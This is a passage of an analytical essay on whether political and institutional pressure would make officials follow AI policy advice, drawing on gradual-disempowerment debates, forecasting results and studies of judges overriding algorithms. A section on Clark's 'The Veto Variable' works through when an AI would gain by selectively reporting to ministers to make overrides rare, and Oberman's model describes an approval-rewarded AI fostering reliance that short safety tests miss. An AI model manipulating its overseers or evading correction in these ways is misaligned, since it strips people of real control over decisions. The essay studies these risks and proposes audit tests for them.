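If a and b are equal, growth abroad drops out of the second line, and voters respond only to national growth. A large a is therefore not enough to show that voters compare countries; b must also be clearly smaller than a. The three political scientists re-analysed the data with this in mind and found little evidence that voters compare countries. Later work using their approach suggests that relative growth matters more to a government's vote in countries that trade more, so voters may compare in some countries and not in others.

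People may also care about only a few comparisons. In *Which Comparison Counts?* (2026, not yet peer reviewed), survey respondents in Mexico preferred to see their municipality compared with others nearby. If voters think about countries in the same way, the success of a country on another continent that followed AI advice would put little pressure on the finance minister.

Even if Kayser and Peress are right, their finding concerns overall growth, and the effect of one tax reform on that would be too small to notice. If a government overrode good advice on dozens of questions, its country could fall visibly behind others, but voters would find it hard to blame a minister for rejecting a single recommendation. Voters can also forgive bad results that they do see. In Turkey, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan won re-election in 2023 amid high inflation, after years of overriding conventional advice on interest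 rates.

### When the opposition has the same AI

Opposition parties could let voters judge the minister before the results are known. If the opposition uses the same AI system as the minister, it can ask the same question and publish the answer on the day she rejects it. Voters who accept that the system is right 90% of the time would then raise their estimate of the probability that B is right from 30% to 79%. Abolishing the reduced rate would become the popular policy, and the minister would lose support at once.

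This works only if voters trust the AI enough. If they think it is right 70% of the time, its recommendation moves them to an even split between A and B. If they think it is right 60% of the time, they still prefer A. The effect depends on how accurate voters believe the AI is, so an excellent adviser with a poor reputation would create little pressure.

The opposition also wants votes, and publishing the AI's advice may not be the best way to win them. If most people distrust the AI, the opposition will do better to defend cheap food and attack any minister who follows its advice. Maskin and Tirole asked why the bodies that evaluate elected officials, such as the US General Accounting Office, are mostly unelected, and tentatively answered that evaluators who needed votes would pander too. An unelected audit office that published the AI's recommendations would therefore pressure the government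 more dependably than a rival party would.

Access to the same AI system could also change arguments inside a government. *Individual accountability, collective decision-making* models politicians who must choose a policy together, each with private evidence about which is best. Under some conditions, they misrepresent their evidence so that their colleagues will adopt a popular policy. A finance minister would find it harder to misrepresent evidence if every cabinet member could ask the AI about the policy.

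If both parties promise B, voters will get it whoever wins, so they will choose between the parties on other issues. The minister may still feel compelled to follow the advice, because breaking her promise and keeping the reduced rate would give the opposition something to campaign on again. She has much more freedom if both parties promise A. Voters who want the reform then have no major party to turn to, so she can override the AI without losing them to her main rival.

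In Maskin and Tirole's model of campaign promises, candidates must keep their promises. If candidates will promise anything to win, they all pander. If they promise only what they themselves want, and there are many of them, voters can infer which policy is right from which one most candidates support. Majority support would be a less reliable guide if the candidates all relied on the same AI, because a mistake by that AI could mislead most of them at once.

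A shared AI also affects what voters can learn from failure. In the 2001 model, a failed policy counts against a leader because it suggests that her information was poor. If the challenger would have received the same recommendation and followed it, voters learn little from the failure about which of them would do better next time. They would then have less reason to remove a minister who followed bad advice, but not one who overrode good advice. If voters in the numerical example re-elect half of the ministers who follow the AI and turn out to be wrong, following it is the better choice for a minister when q is above about 22%, compared with 25% before.

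## Theory: how followed advice could leave humans in charge only in name

If a finance minister follows every AI recommendation, she still signs every budget, but her signature may no longer make any difference. In that case her control is nominal, meaning she has the formal power to decide but no longer influences the decisions. British monarchs are in roughly this position. A bill becomes law only with royal assent, and no monarch has refused it since 1708.

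Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four co-authors made the best-known case that AI could leave people in charge of whole societies only in name in *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025). They expect people to lose influence over the economy, culture and the state, with each loss making the others worse. Their argument about the state bears most directly on AI advice.

### States that no longer need their citizens

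Kulveit, Douglas and their co-authors argue that states have served their citizens partly because they needed them to pay taxes, do the state's work and fight in its army. A government that treats its citizens badly risks lost revenue, strikes and soldiers who refuse orders. If AI systems do most of the work and fighting, and most tax revenue comes from AI companies, citizens can no longer hurt the government much by withdrawing their cooperation. They may keep the vote, but the state has less reason to respect it.

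The paper gives three incentives for states to adopt AI anyway. A state that holds back falls behind geopolitical rivals that use AI to become stronger. Even a state with no rivals has a reason to adopt AI, because it can do a ministry's work faster and more cheaply. AI also gives a government more control over its population.

Pressure from voters is not among the three, so the claim that elections will force leaders to follow AI advice is an addition to this account. It applies only early on, because voters can punish a minister for overriding good advice only while they can still remove her. If the state stopped depending on its citizens and then stopped respecting elections, she would no longer need to fear voters.

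As AI enters government, politicians would still make the formal decisions, but they would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and "what the law even is". The last question may matter most, because a minister who dislikes a recommendation might ask whether the law allows her to reject it, and an AI would answer that question too.

Kulveit, Douglas and their co-authors distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative form, people gradually lose influence compared with AI systems, though they may live comfortably. In the absolute form, people can no longer protect their basic interests, and a state that treats human decisions as a source of delay or a security risk may act against them.

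Their main historical comparison is with rentier states, which depend on income from natural resources. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing AI use, repeats the comparison and claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where governments have spent oil money generously on citizens who have little say in politics. Those two countries are better examples of relative than absolute disempowerment.

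*Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) offers as a counterexample Norway, a democracy that puts its oil profits into a fund that plausibly benefits most of its people. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and it still needs its citizens' work and taxes. Its experience suggests that established institutions can survive large outside revenue, but it doesn't show whether they would survive in a state that hardly needed workers.

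### Whether leaders would notice and stop it

In an online discussion of the paper, one reader objected that politicians could simply fix the problem. He assumed that developers can keep AI systems from seriously lying or tampering with evidence, that AIs don't receive strong property rights, and that there is no global war. Under those conditions, he argued, politicians would stay aware of the effects of the state's AI systems, even if they couldn't follow the systems' reasoning, and could replace any system that produced obviously bad results.

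One of the paper's authors agreed with much of this but replied that noticing harm is often not enough. Politicians already leave harmful systems in place because parties and rival states give them reasons to. Another participant compared the problem to climate change, where scientists have described the danger in detail but governments still haven't coordinated an adequate response.

The climate comparison fits only some decisions. A country that cuts its emissions pays the whole cost but shares the benefit with the world, so each government is tempted to leave the effort to others. A state that slows its military decisions so that officers can check them faces the same problem, unless its rivals slow down too. But if an AI system gives a finance minister bad tax advice, her own country suffers the harm and would gain from replacing the system, so she doesn't need a treaty to replace it.

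The objection is also weaker where the harm is gradual. If thousands of pensioners can't heat their homes after a tax reform, the minister will hear about it. But she may never notice that a decade of individually reasonable recommendations has moved the tax burden from AI companies to households, especially if the same AI system writes her briefings. Even if she can replace the system, she may have few alternatives except other systems that give similar advice. She would still choose which adviser to follow, but she would lose most of her influence over individual decisions.

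*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a longer critique, questions how the process could disempower the leaders. Only a few states and companies lead in AI, and a few dozen people run them. If their AI systems are truthful and do what they want, the leaders will hear that they are about to lose control. Because they deal with each other repeatedly, they should then be able to agree to stop. The critique accepts that ordinary citizens could lose their influence, but it calls this a concentration of power in a small group. It guesses, without a calculation, that scenarios in which everybody loses power despite aligned AI are about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

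Kulveit answered that a government's AI systems would probably serve the institution rather than the person at the top of it. His example was His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority. Its predecessors began collecting customs in about the thirteenth century, when the king had a large say in the taxes and could spend the money. The authority still collects taxes in the king's name, but he no longer controls it. Kulveit thought that AI systems loyal to a president personally would result in something like a dictatorship, which both officials and citizens would resist.

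The tax authority shows that an institution can become independent of its nominal head, but another participant in the discussion pointed out that English kings lost their powers after trying to use them. Charles I defied Parliament, lost a civil war and was executed, and James II lost his throne. A president would probably notice the first time her AI systems disobeyed an order, and she would have the police and the courts on her side if people still ran them.

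The two sides also disagree about whether such an outcome would be bad. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that well-aligned AI could be wiser and less selfish than human leaders, so refusing to hand over decisions might be a serious mistake. This argument defends leaving humans in charge only in name, but it doesn't make that outcome less likely. In an interview Robert Wiblin recorded in August 2025, David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, maintained the stronger claim that people will lose control even if every AI does exactly what it is told.

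Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kulveit and his co-authors describe only feedback that makes matters worse, such as job losses that weaken citizens, who then lose more protection. He thinks a society would resist a slide towards catastrophe, and that they leave out feedback that could slow or reverse it, including protest, organised opposition and changes in how people understand AI.

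This criticism is fair, because the account covers several decades and gives the public so small a part. Surveys offer some idea of how voters would react to leaders who rely on AI. But people have to object while they still have some leverage, and each step may be too small to provoke them. Jedlička doesn't promise a good outcome either, since he expects that fear of advanced AI could itself cause serious social conflict.

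### How reliance can grow without any pressure

A minister could also lose control through habit. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, modelled a person who receives advice from an AI that can do nothing except talk. In each round she follows the advice with probability ε and otherwise does what she had planned. Following advice builds reliance, and reliance fades when she stops:

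next ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

Here η measures how strongly the AI's messages encourage reliance, and δ measures how quickly that reliance fades. Oberman defines a person's power as the result she can guarantee whatever the AI says.

Suppose the finance minister would make the right decision 70% of the time on her own and the AI is right 90% of the time. She starts by following it automatically in 10% of decisions, with η at 0.15 and δ at 0.05. These numbers are invented for illustration.

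| Round | Share of decisions that follow the AI | Right decisions with good advice | Right decisions with the worst advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 72% | 63% |
| After 5 | 54% | 81% | 32% |
| After 10 | 68% | 84% | 22% |
| Eventually | 75% | 85% | 18% |

Her results improve in every round, so neither she nor her voters see anything wrong, but the share of decisions she could get right with a bad adviser falls from 63% to 18%. The last column exaggerates the danger, because a real minister would notice a run of terrible advice and stop following it. But she might not notice advice that was only slightly worse or that served the interests of the company supplying it.

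An adviser may also have a reason to encourage reliance. Oberman considers an AI that developers reward whenever the user approves of its answer. Building reliance lowers approval at first and raises it later, so the AI benefits only if the relationship lasts long enough. In one worked example, the AI's best strategy is never to build reliance in sessions of fifteen rounds, but to build it in sessions of sixteen. A safety test on short conversations could therefore miss behaviour that appears over a minister's whole term.

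Oberman finds that regularly erasing the AI's memory can remove this incentive, and that a fixed limit on how much a person follows the advice also limits how much power they can lose. A ministry could set such a limit by reserving some decisions for officials who work without the system. Neither measure undoes the effects of decisions already made.

Oberman's model leaves out how good ministers learn from advice and form their own plans. A minister who comes to understand the case for a tax reform may be better at judging the next one. Oberman's result applies only when she defers to the advice. His model contains no elections, markets or rival states, so this kind of loss doesn't require competition, though competition could speed it up by leaving ministers less time to check the advice.

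### How one well-meaning AI could do it

Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, reaches the same conclusion without assuming competition. He imagines a single capable AI whose goal, human welfare, is correctly specified and which people can override at any time. If the AI is sure of its goal and its competence, it treats every override as a possible setback. Its expected loss is v × L, where v is the probability of an override and L is the loss an override would cause.

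An AI that values human welfare can't gain by destroying humanity. But it can reduce v while everybody stays healthy and prosperous, for example by making itself indispensable or by influencing what officials believe. In the extreme case, people keep the right to override it but never effectively use it.

Whether such a campaign pays depends on what it costs and on the risk of getting caught. Suppose that complete success at its goal is worth 100 points to the AI, and there is a 10% chance of an override that would cost it 50. Its expected loss is 5. Selective reporting to ministers would cost half a point and has a 60% chance of recovering 4 of those 5 points. If there is a 2% chance that officials catch it and respond with an intervention that costs 50, the AI's expected gain is

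0.6 × 4 − 0.5 − 0.02 × (50 − 5) = 1.0.

If the chance of getting caught is 5%, the result is −0.35, and the AI does better by accepting oversight. These numbers are again invented, but the formula is Clark's. The formula also implies that the AI gains least from manipulation where overrides are already rare. With a 1% chance of an override, its expected loss is only half a point, so a manipulation campaign that itself used up half a point could never leave the AI better off.

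Clark argues that an AI concerned for welfare could still manipulate people, even though manipulation makes them worse off, because it needs to mislead only the few who hold the power to override it. A country of 50 million might have 50 such officials. Even if misleading them destroyed half of each official's welfare, the total loss would equal the welfare of 25 people. A policy that raised every citizen's welfare by one part in a million would add twice that much.

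Clark identifies several ways to prevent this result. The AI might treat people's autonomy as something it must never violate, or count unaccountable government as a harm to everybody under it. It might also expect officials to catch its mistakes, so that their power to override it would help it reach its goal. His argument applies only to an AI that pursues a settled goal and has none of these reasons to preserve oversight, and he accepts that researchers dispute how common such systems are. The argument would not apply to a system that answers ministers' questions and has no goals of its own.

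Competition is therefore one cause of nominal control among several. If states agreed to go on overriding their AI advisers, that would relieve the pressure that Kulveit and his co-authors describe, but it wouldn't address Clark's AI or a minister's habits. Clark's argument doesn't show that AI advice will become effectively compulsory, because in his story nobody punishes a leader for refusing it. The AI has arranged matters so that she doesn't want to refuse. Competition matters more once she does want to, because a government with strong rivals might not dare to take decisions back from its AI advisers, while one without rivals could do so with little risk.

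### Telling real control from nominal control

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control could shrink too subtly for anyone to notice before it is gone, and calls for a formal definition of gradual disempowerment. Douglas and Duvenaud have since worked with Mrinank Sharma and Miles McCain on disempowerment in people's everyday use of language models, but a ministry needs its own tests, and three follow from the arguments above.

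One test of whether officials are still in charge is whether they ever override the AI. Researchers have measured how often officials override algorithms, but the rate means little without an estimate of how often the algorithm was wrong. If a finance ministry receives 200 recommendations a year and 10% are wrong, officials who catch half of the errors should override at least ten. If they override none for several years, they have probably stopped checking or no longer dare to refuse. The ministry could find out more by planting a few recommendations it knows are wrong and counting how many its officials reject.

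The second is whether overrides change outcomes. Suppose the minister refuses to end the reduced tax rate on food and heating. If the AI system then drafts three alternative budgets that all end the reduced rate under another name, her refusal has changed nothing. An auditor could follow a sample of overrides for a few years and check whether the policies ministers chose took effect.

The third is whether officials can still decide unaided. A ministry could prepare one budget in five without the system and have outsiders compare the results. This matters because skills fade when people don't use them, an effect Oberman's model leaves out. In the example above, if the minister's own success rate fell from 70% to 50%, the share of right decisions she could guarantee after ten rounds would fall from 22% to 16%.

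*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes having little influence now from permanently losing any realistic way to get it back. A ministry that never overrides its AI but can still write a budget could regain its influence. If nobody there can write a budget any more, the ministry may be unable to carry out an order to switch the AI off.

A low override rate may also mean that the system has earned officials' trust. Clark distinguishes trust, where officials have an accurate view of what the system does and choose not to intervene, from capture, where the system has distorted their information. Officials' behaviour looks the same in both cases, but an independent audit office could help to tell them apart by giving the minister its own figures on past recommendations. If she then overrides the system more often, its reports were probably misleading her. This works only while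 the auditors can judge the advice, and Clark warns that humans may lose that ability as AI improves.

The tests can also distinguish a minister under pressure from one who has become dependent. The minister under pressure can write a budget without the AI, and her officials would carry it out, but she never overrides the AI because she expects to lose the next election if she does. If voters stopped punishing her for using her own judgement, she would use it again, whereas the dependent minister would still follow the AI because she no longer knows how to write a budget.

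## Experiments and field studies: what happens when officials override an algorithm

Whether a finance minister loses anything by overriding her AI system depends on how often she is right when they disagree. Researchers have hardly studied this for ministers, but they have studied people who make many similar decisions, such as hiring managers and bail judges, and found that most of them did worse when they overrode an algorithm. Those algorithms were far simpler than today's AI systems, so we need separate evidence of how good current AI advice is.

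### How well AI systems forecast events

Much of the evidence comes from forecasting tournaments. Entrants estimate the probability of future events, such as oil being above a certain price in three months, and organisers score the estimates once the outcome is clear.

Until recently, people won these contests easily. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares a team of professional forecasters with a team of the best AI programs. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by 20 points on the platform's scale. In early 2026, they led by 1.25 points on 99 questions, a gap that could easily have been chance. Individually, nine of the ten professionals still beat every AI program.

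In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could no longer statistically distinguish several AI systems from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. In September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

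The claim of parity has a weakness. The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on newer questions, and it accepts that this estimate gets less reliable with time. Good Judgment makes the same objection in *Not So Fast*. It sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is sound.

Some of the institute's questions also come from prediction markets, where people bet on events. Entrants are given the market price before they answer these questions. Dominus (2026) reanalysed the scores and found that none of the 527 entrants, human or AI, reliably beat that price. An AI can score well by staying close to the price, even if it adds no information to it.

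The minister needs to know about jobs in four years, but the Metaculus Cup covers only four months. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, told the Hindustan Times that he thinks people still forecast better than AI over periods of years, though nobody has been able to test this rigorously. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with another AI company, compares the recent tournaments to exhibition matches.

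Even with these reservations, good forecasts have become very cheap. Jeffrey Liang, who built the AI that won the cup, estimates he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. Superforecasters can charge more than $10,000 for one forecast and take a week, while one AI company charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. An opposition party could easily afford to check the minister's forecasts.

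### From forecasts to policy advice

To decide what to do about unemployment, a minister needs more than a forecast of it. She needs to know how many people would have jobs if she abolished the reduced tax rate on food and heating, and how many would if she kept it.

An official deciding whether to raise taxes needs a causal forecast, which isolates the effect of her decision. A conditional forecast only predicts what will happen if she raises them. Governments often raise taxes when the economy is already in trouble, so an AI could correctly predict high unemployment after a tax rise even if the tax rise caused none of it.

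AI systems may be worse at both. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Astral Codex Ten blog, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AIs on conditional questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Researchers there thought AIs were still behind the best superforecasters on such questions, but they had no current measurement. They are using a strategy game to test causal forecasts, because they can load a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

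*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) provides more direct evidence. Vivalt gave AI models the published plans of economic studies, nearly all of them randomised experiments, and asked them to predict the results. To keep the models from recalling the results, she used papers that appeared after their training data ended. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, made 862 predictions for 21 papers, with a median error of 0.053 standard deviations, or about five points on a school test with a standard deviation of 100 points.

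The errors were small partly because the effects were small. Always predicting no effect would have given a mean squared error of 0.040, compared with 0.021 for the model. But some of the model's error came from chance variation in the experiments, which no forecaster could have predicted. Where Vivalt could subtract this variation, the figures were 0.038 and 0.015. The models were also reasonably well calibrated. For five of the six she tested, the 80% prediction ranges contained the result about 75% to 83% of the time.

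These are impressive results for a method that takes minutes, but Vivalt did not ask human experts the same questions. She also started with more than 14,000 possible questions and could match only 1,459 closely enough to published results. A minister's questions are usually vaguer than those, and most reforms never go through an experiment. Two studies in her initial collection, on school phone bans and on banning the purchase of sugary drinks with food benefits, examined policies already in force, which is closer to what a government has to judge.

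Advising also includes designing policy. *Can Large Language Models Become Policy Refinement Partners?* (2025) describes a blind comparison in which experts ranked recommendations for China's social security system from human researchers and two AI models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. The models were weak at balancing the interests of different groups and at limiting the risk to public finances. Newer models have since overtaken both and may not have these weaknesses. But ministers rely heavily on these skills, and tournaments don't test them.

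Even with a perfect causal forecast, she would still have to choose between values. If she refused the reform because she thought the jobs were not worth the hardship to poor households, researchers who judged her only by the number of jobs would count her refusal as a mistake. This affects how to read the studies of overrides, because they too score people on one or two outcomes.

### What overriding cost managers and judges

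*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that hired people for the same kind of low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms introduced an online test that rated each applicant green, yellow or red. Managers saw the ratings but could hire whomever they preferred. The data cover nearly 266,000 hires, of which about 91,000 were made by 445 managers after the test was introduced.

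The main measure of a good hire was how long the person stayed. Of the workers who had left, half left within 99 days, even though the firms spent weeks training them. Those rated green stayed 12 days longer on average than those rated yellow, who stayed 18 days longer than those rated red. According to an early draft of *Discretion in Hiring*, introducing the test lengthened the average stay by about 15%.

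Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception each time a manager hired one applicant while a higher-rated one went unhired. Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, even when they were choosing from similar applicants. These managers might have been trading longer service for higher productivity, but there was no sign of this where firms recorded output per hour.

The study has two main weaknesses. The data don't include job offers, so if all of a manager's green applicants turned her down, she appears to have overridden the test. And the firms did not decide at random which managers would make exceptions. Hoffman and colleagues ran further checks on both problems, but their evidence is still weaker than an experiment's. The study also compares managers only with each other. Those who made many exceptions did worse than those who made few, but a manager who made a few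 well-chosen exceptions might still have done better than one who made none.

Judges provide a harder test, because they know more about each case. Bail judges decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined judges who received an algorithm's recommendation and could overrule it. The judges also knew things that the algorithm ignored, such as the details of the charges and the defendant's mental health. They overrode 12% of recommendations to release low-risk defendants and 54% of recommendations to detain high-risk ones, according to a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*.

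When judges overrode the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than it did, and most did no better than if they had picked which cases to override at random. Angelova and colleagues had to estimate this indirectly, because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if the judge had released him.

Differences in values don't explain the result well, though some judges may accept more risk than the algorithm's recommendations allow. A judge who was only more lenient would release the least dangerous of the defendants the algorithm recommended detaining, and so would do better than chance.

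The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Angelova and colleagues found suggestive evidence that these judges made more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked and were less likely to overreact to dramatic events. If a ministry could identify officials like these, it would get better decisions by letting them override the AI than by following it every time.

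The importance of choosing overrides well is easy to calculate. Take decisions with two options, where rejecting wrong advice always leads to the right choice. If the AI is right 90% of the time and an official overrides 10% of its recommendations, her results depend on how many of the rejected recommendations were actually wrong:

| Share of rejected recommendations that were wrong | Right decisions overall |
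|---|---|
| 10% (rejected at random) | 82% |
| 30% | 86% |
| 50% | 90% |
| 70% | 94% |

An official improves on the AI only if most of the recommendations she rejects are wrong. If the AI is right 90% of the time and 30% of the recommendations she rejects are wrong, she finds errors at three times the rate expected by chance but still makes the results worse. As the AI improves, she also has to override it less often to avoid doing harm. If it were right 97% of the time, rejecting 10% of its recommendations would reduce her success rate to 93% at best, because at least seven of every ten she rejected would have been good.

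### A trial with language models

The test in the hiring study and the algorithm in the bail study produced simple ratings or recommendations. Language models, which can write and explain, are newer in government offices, and there are few controlled trials of them. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes one, conducted with the officials who decide unemployment claims in Colorado.

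When a worker and an employer disagree about why a job ended, an official has to send them further questions. Researchers trained language models on past claims to suggest topics and draft the questions, which officials could edit or delete. They used real past cases to compare questions from the AI alone, from officials using it and from officials working without it.

Officials rated the system highly, and its questions were much better than those in the state's old files. But in the trial, officials without the AI did just as well and took no longer. The AI may have made work more consistent from one official to another.

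The result shows how easily a government could overestimate an AI system. A state that surveyed its officials and looked at the old files would have concluded that the AI had been a great success. A neighbouring state that declined to buy it would then seem to be falling behind, although its officials were doing equally good work.

The trial has limits as evidence about current AI. To protect claimants' privacy, the models had to run on the state's own computers, so the researchers could not use the strongest commercial systems. The AI also drafted questions rather than recommending whether to pay a claim, so officials had no recommendation to override.

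### How often officials override

Officials' willingness to override an algorithm varies widely between offices. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a computer program to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the category but did so in fewer than one in 100 cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group. The reasons included lack of time, a belief that the program was objective, and fear of trouble with supervisors, which is the only one of the three that amounts to pressure to comply.

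Sentencing judges in Virginia were much more independent. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that risk scores affected sentences but that judges often departed from them. In particular, judges were lenient with young defendants, whom the algorithm rated as high-risk because young people reoffend more. Many people think youth is a reason for mercy, so these overrides may reflect values more than poor prediction. The scores did not clearly reduce reoffending, partly because of these overrides.

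When officials do comply, they may be showing automation bias, which means accepting a machine's output even when other available evidence shows it is wrong. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for this bias in three experiments in the Netherlands (*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, 2023). Participants received a prediction that conflicted with other evidence and were told that it came from either an algorithm or a human expert. They were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert.

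The 904 participants in the second experiment were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about an ethnic group, whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. It did not reappear in the third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, which took place soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had used a discriminatory algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits. The scandal may have made civil servants more careful.

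Uneven compliance can cause unequal treatment even without stereotypes. The economist Alex Albright studied bail judges in Kentucky and found that recommendations to be lenient widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores. Some judges followed the recommendations more than others. If the judges who followed them more also saw more white defendants, the gap would grow even if no judge treated the two groups differently.

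Automation failures are a reason not to discourage overrides too strongly. Magesh and colleagues describe how a system that Michigan introduced in 2013 to detect unemployment fraud falsely accused more than 20,000 people, some of whom faced fines of up to $100,000. Punishing every override would deter officials from stopping such a system.

### Why overriding can be riskier than complying

An official's position may depend less on how often she is right than on whether she is blamed when she is wrong. If a decision turns out badly after she followed the AI, she can say that she used the approved system, but if she overrode it, her supervisor has a record of the advice she rejected.

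Suppose that wrongly overriding the AI brings her three times as much blame as wrongly following it. Let p be the probability, in her own judgement, that the recommendation is wrong. Her expected blame is 3 × (1 − p) if she overrides and 1 × p if she complies, so overriding is safer only if

p > 3/4.

An official who is 70% sure that the AI is wrong would therefore still follow it. Ministers might face the same kind of compulsion, but here it operates on the scale of one office. The factor of three is invented, and researchers have only partly measured the real one.

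The best field evidence is from Kentucky, where judges could already see a defendant's risk score when the state began to add a bail recommendation based on it. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that the recommendations changed decisions even though the predictions stayed the same. Albright found that recommendations to be lenient increased lenient bail by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. Since the recommendations gave judges no new information about defendants, she thinks they reduced judges' liability for mistakes. If a defendant released on the algorithm's recommendation commits a crime, the judge can put some of the blame on the algorithm.

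Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer tested blame more directly in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021). They asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose patient was harmed after an AI gave advice. When the AI had recommended the standard treatment, people held the doctor less liable if he had accepted the advice than if he had rejected it. When it had recommended an unusual treatment, they did not hold him less liable for rejecting the advice.

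The penalty for overriding was clearest when the AI agreed with normal practice. A minister who rejected a conventional recommendation, such as keeping a budget deficit within its usual limits, would be defying both the AI and most economists. If she rejected a radical one, she might not face extra blame. This matters for the argument that AI advice will become compulsory, because advice that improves on current policy will often be unconventional.

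Elections can also change how judges respond to an algorithm. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, but soon afterwards they returned to their usual behaviour. Pretrial misconduct hardly changed, so the extra compliance did little to make voters safer.

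This is rare direct evidence that elections can push officials towards an algorithm's advice. But the judges may have been trying to look tough on crime, and the algorithm may just have happened to recommend what they thought voters wanted. A released defendant who commits a serious crime may appear on the news, whereas few people hear about one who stayed in jail unnecessarily. A judge who expected voters to prefer leniency might have moved away from the same recommendations.

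### From single cases to national policy

The managers and judges in these studies worked under conditions that strongly favour an algorithm. Developers could fit a hiring test to the records of thousands of people who had done the same job, but no such records exist for a tax reform that a country has never tried. A firm can also decide that it wants workers who stay and score every manager on that, whereas political parties compete partly over what a government should try to achieve.

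A single override also has little effect on later cases in these settings, whereas a minister's tax decision can change the economy that the AI has to forecast next.

A minister's skill at overriding is also much harder to measure. Suppose a minister is right in 70% of her overrides, and an auditor wants to distinguish her from someone who is right half the time. With an ordinary statistical test, the auditor would need about 40 overrides to have a good chance of telling the difference. A busy bail judge might provide that many in a few months. A minister who rejected five major recommendations a year would need eight years, even if it became clear each time whether she had been right. Most ministers leave office sooner, so an auditor could seldom show whether a minister deserved to be trusted over the AI.

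Finally, a clerk answers to a supervisor who can look up every override and probably helped choose the software, which puts pressure on the clerk to follow it. A minister answers to voters, and if they distrust AI, she could feel pressure to override it.

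## Surveys: what voters say about leaders who rely on AI

In most surveys, people say they don't want AI to have much influence over politicians. If they voted accordingly, a finance minister who followed her AI system's advice would lose support, which would give her a reason to override it. But voters often re-elect politicians who do things they dislike, and researchers have hardly tested whether relying on AI is an exception.

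Some of the distrust concerns AI in general. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* cites a May 2026 Siena University and New York Times poll in which 16% of American registered voters called AI mostly good and 35% called it mostly bad. Tech Policy Press' *Governments are using AI to draft legislation. What could possibly go wrong?* reports an August 2025 survey in which 29% of people in the UK trusted their government to use AI accurately and fairly. Neither question was about policy advice.

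### Advice and decisions

*Democracy by algorithm?* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2025) analyses answers from 990 people in the UK and 2,117 in Japan to the TrustTracker surveys of November 2024. Respondents rated their support for two uses of AI from 1 (no support at all) to 5 (complete support): "AI supporting parliamentarians to take better decisions" and "AI or robots taking decisions for politicians".

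Almost half of the British respondents gave the lowest possible rating to using AI for advice, and nearly four in five gave that rating to letting AI make the decisions. The British averages were 2.12 for advice and 1.40 for decisions. Japanese respondents were less hostile, averaging 2.48 and 2.21, and saw much less difference between the two uses.

The British answer on advice is surprising because the question assumes that AI would help politicians make better decisions. People who gave the lowest rating may not have believed this, or may have thought that better decisions didn't justify the drawbacks. The survey doesn't show which reason they had, but among British respondents, believing that AI has many beneficial uses predicted support for AI advice more strongly than fear of AI predicted opposition. A long run of visibly good advice might therefore reduce opposition, although a correlation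 in one survey is weak evidence of that.

The results also leave out people who skipped a question or answered "don't know", which reduced the British sample from 1,322 to 990. If none of those people firmly opposed AI advice, outright opposition would fall from almost half to a little over a third.

Neither question describes a minister who formally makes every decision but always follows the AI's recommendations. British voters dislike AI decisions much more than AI advice, so their reaction to her could depend on whether they think the AI is advising her or deciding for her.

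Other surveys suggest that small changes in the question strongly affect the answers. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which more than 60% of people approved of a system that gave AI 25% of the weight in decisions and politicians 75%. Formally, that gives AI more power than an adviser has, since politicians can ignore advice completely. Respondents may have been reassured that politicians kept most of the weight.

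Opposition also varies between groups of voters. *Citizen conceptions of democracy and support for artificial intelligence in government* reports that German respondents who were more committed to liberal democracy supported AI less, but only in high-level politics. In the UK, Pickering and colleagues found that support was about half a point higher at the right end of the political scale than at the left end. A right-wing British party might therefore lose slightly less than its rivals by relying on AI advice. In Japan, ideology made no clear difference.

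### Benefits that raise trust and weaken the sense of control

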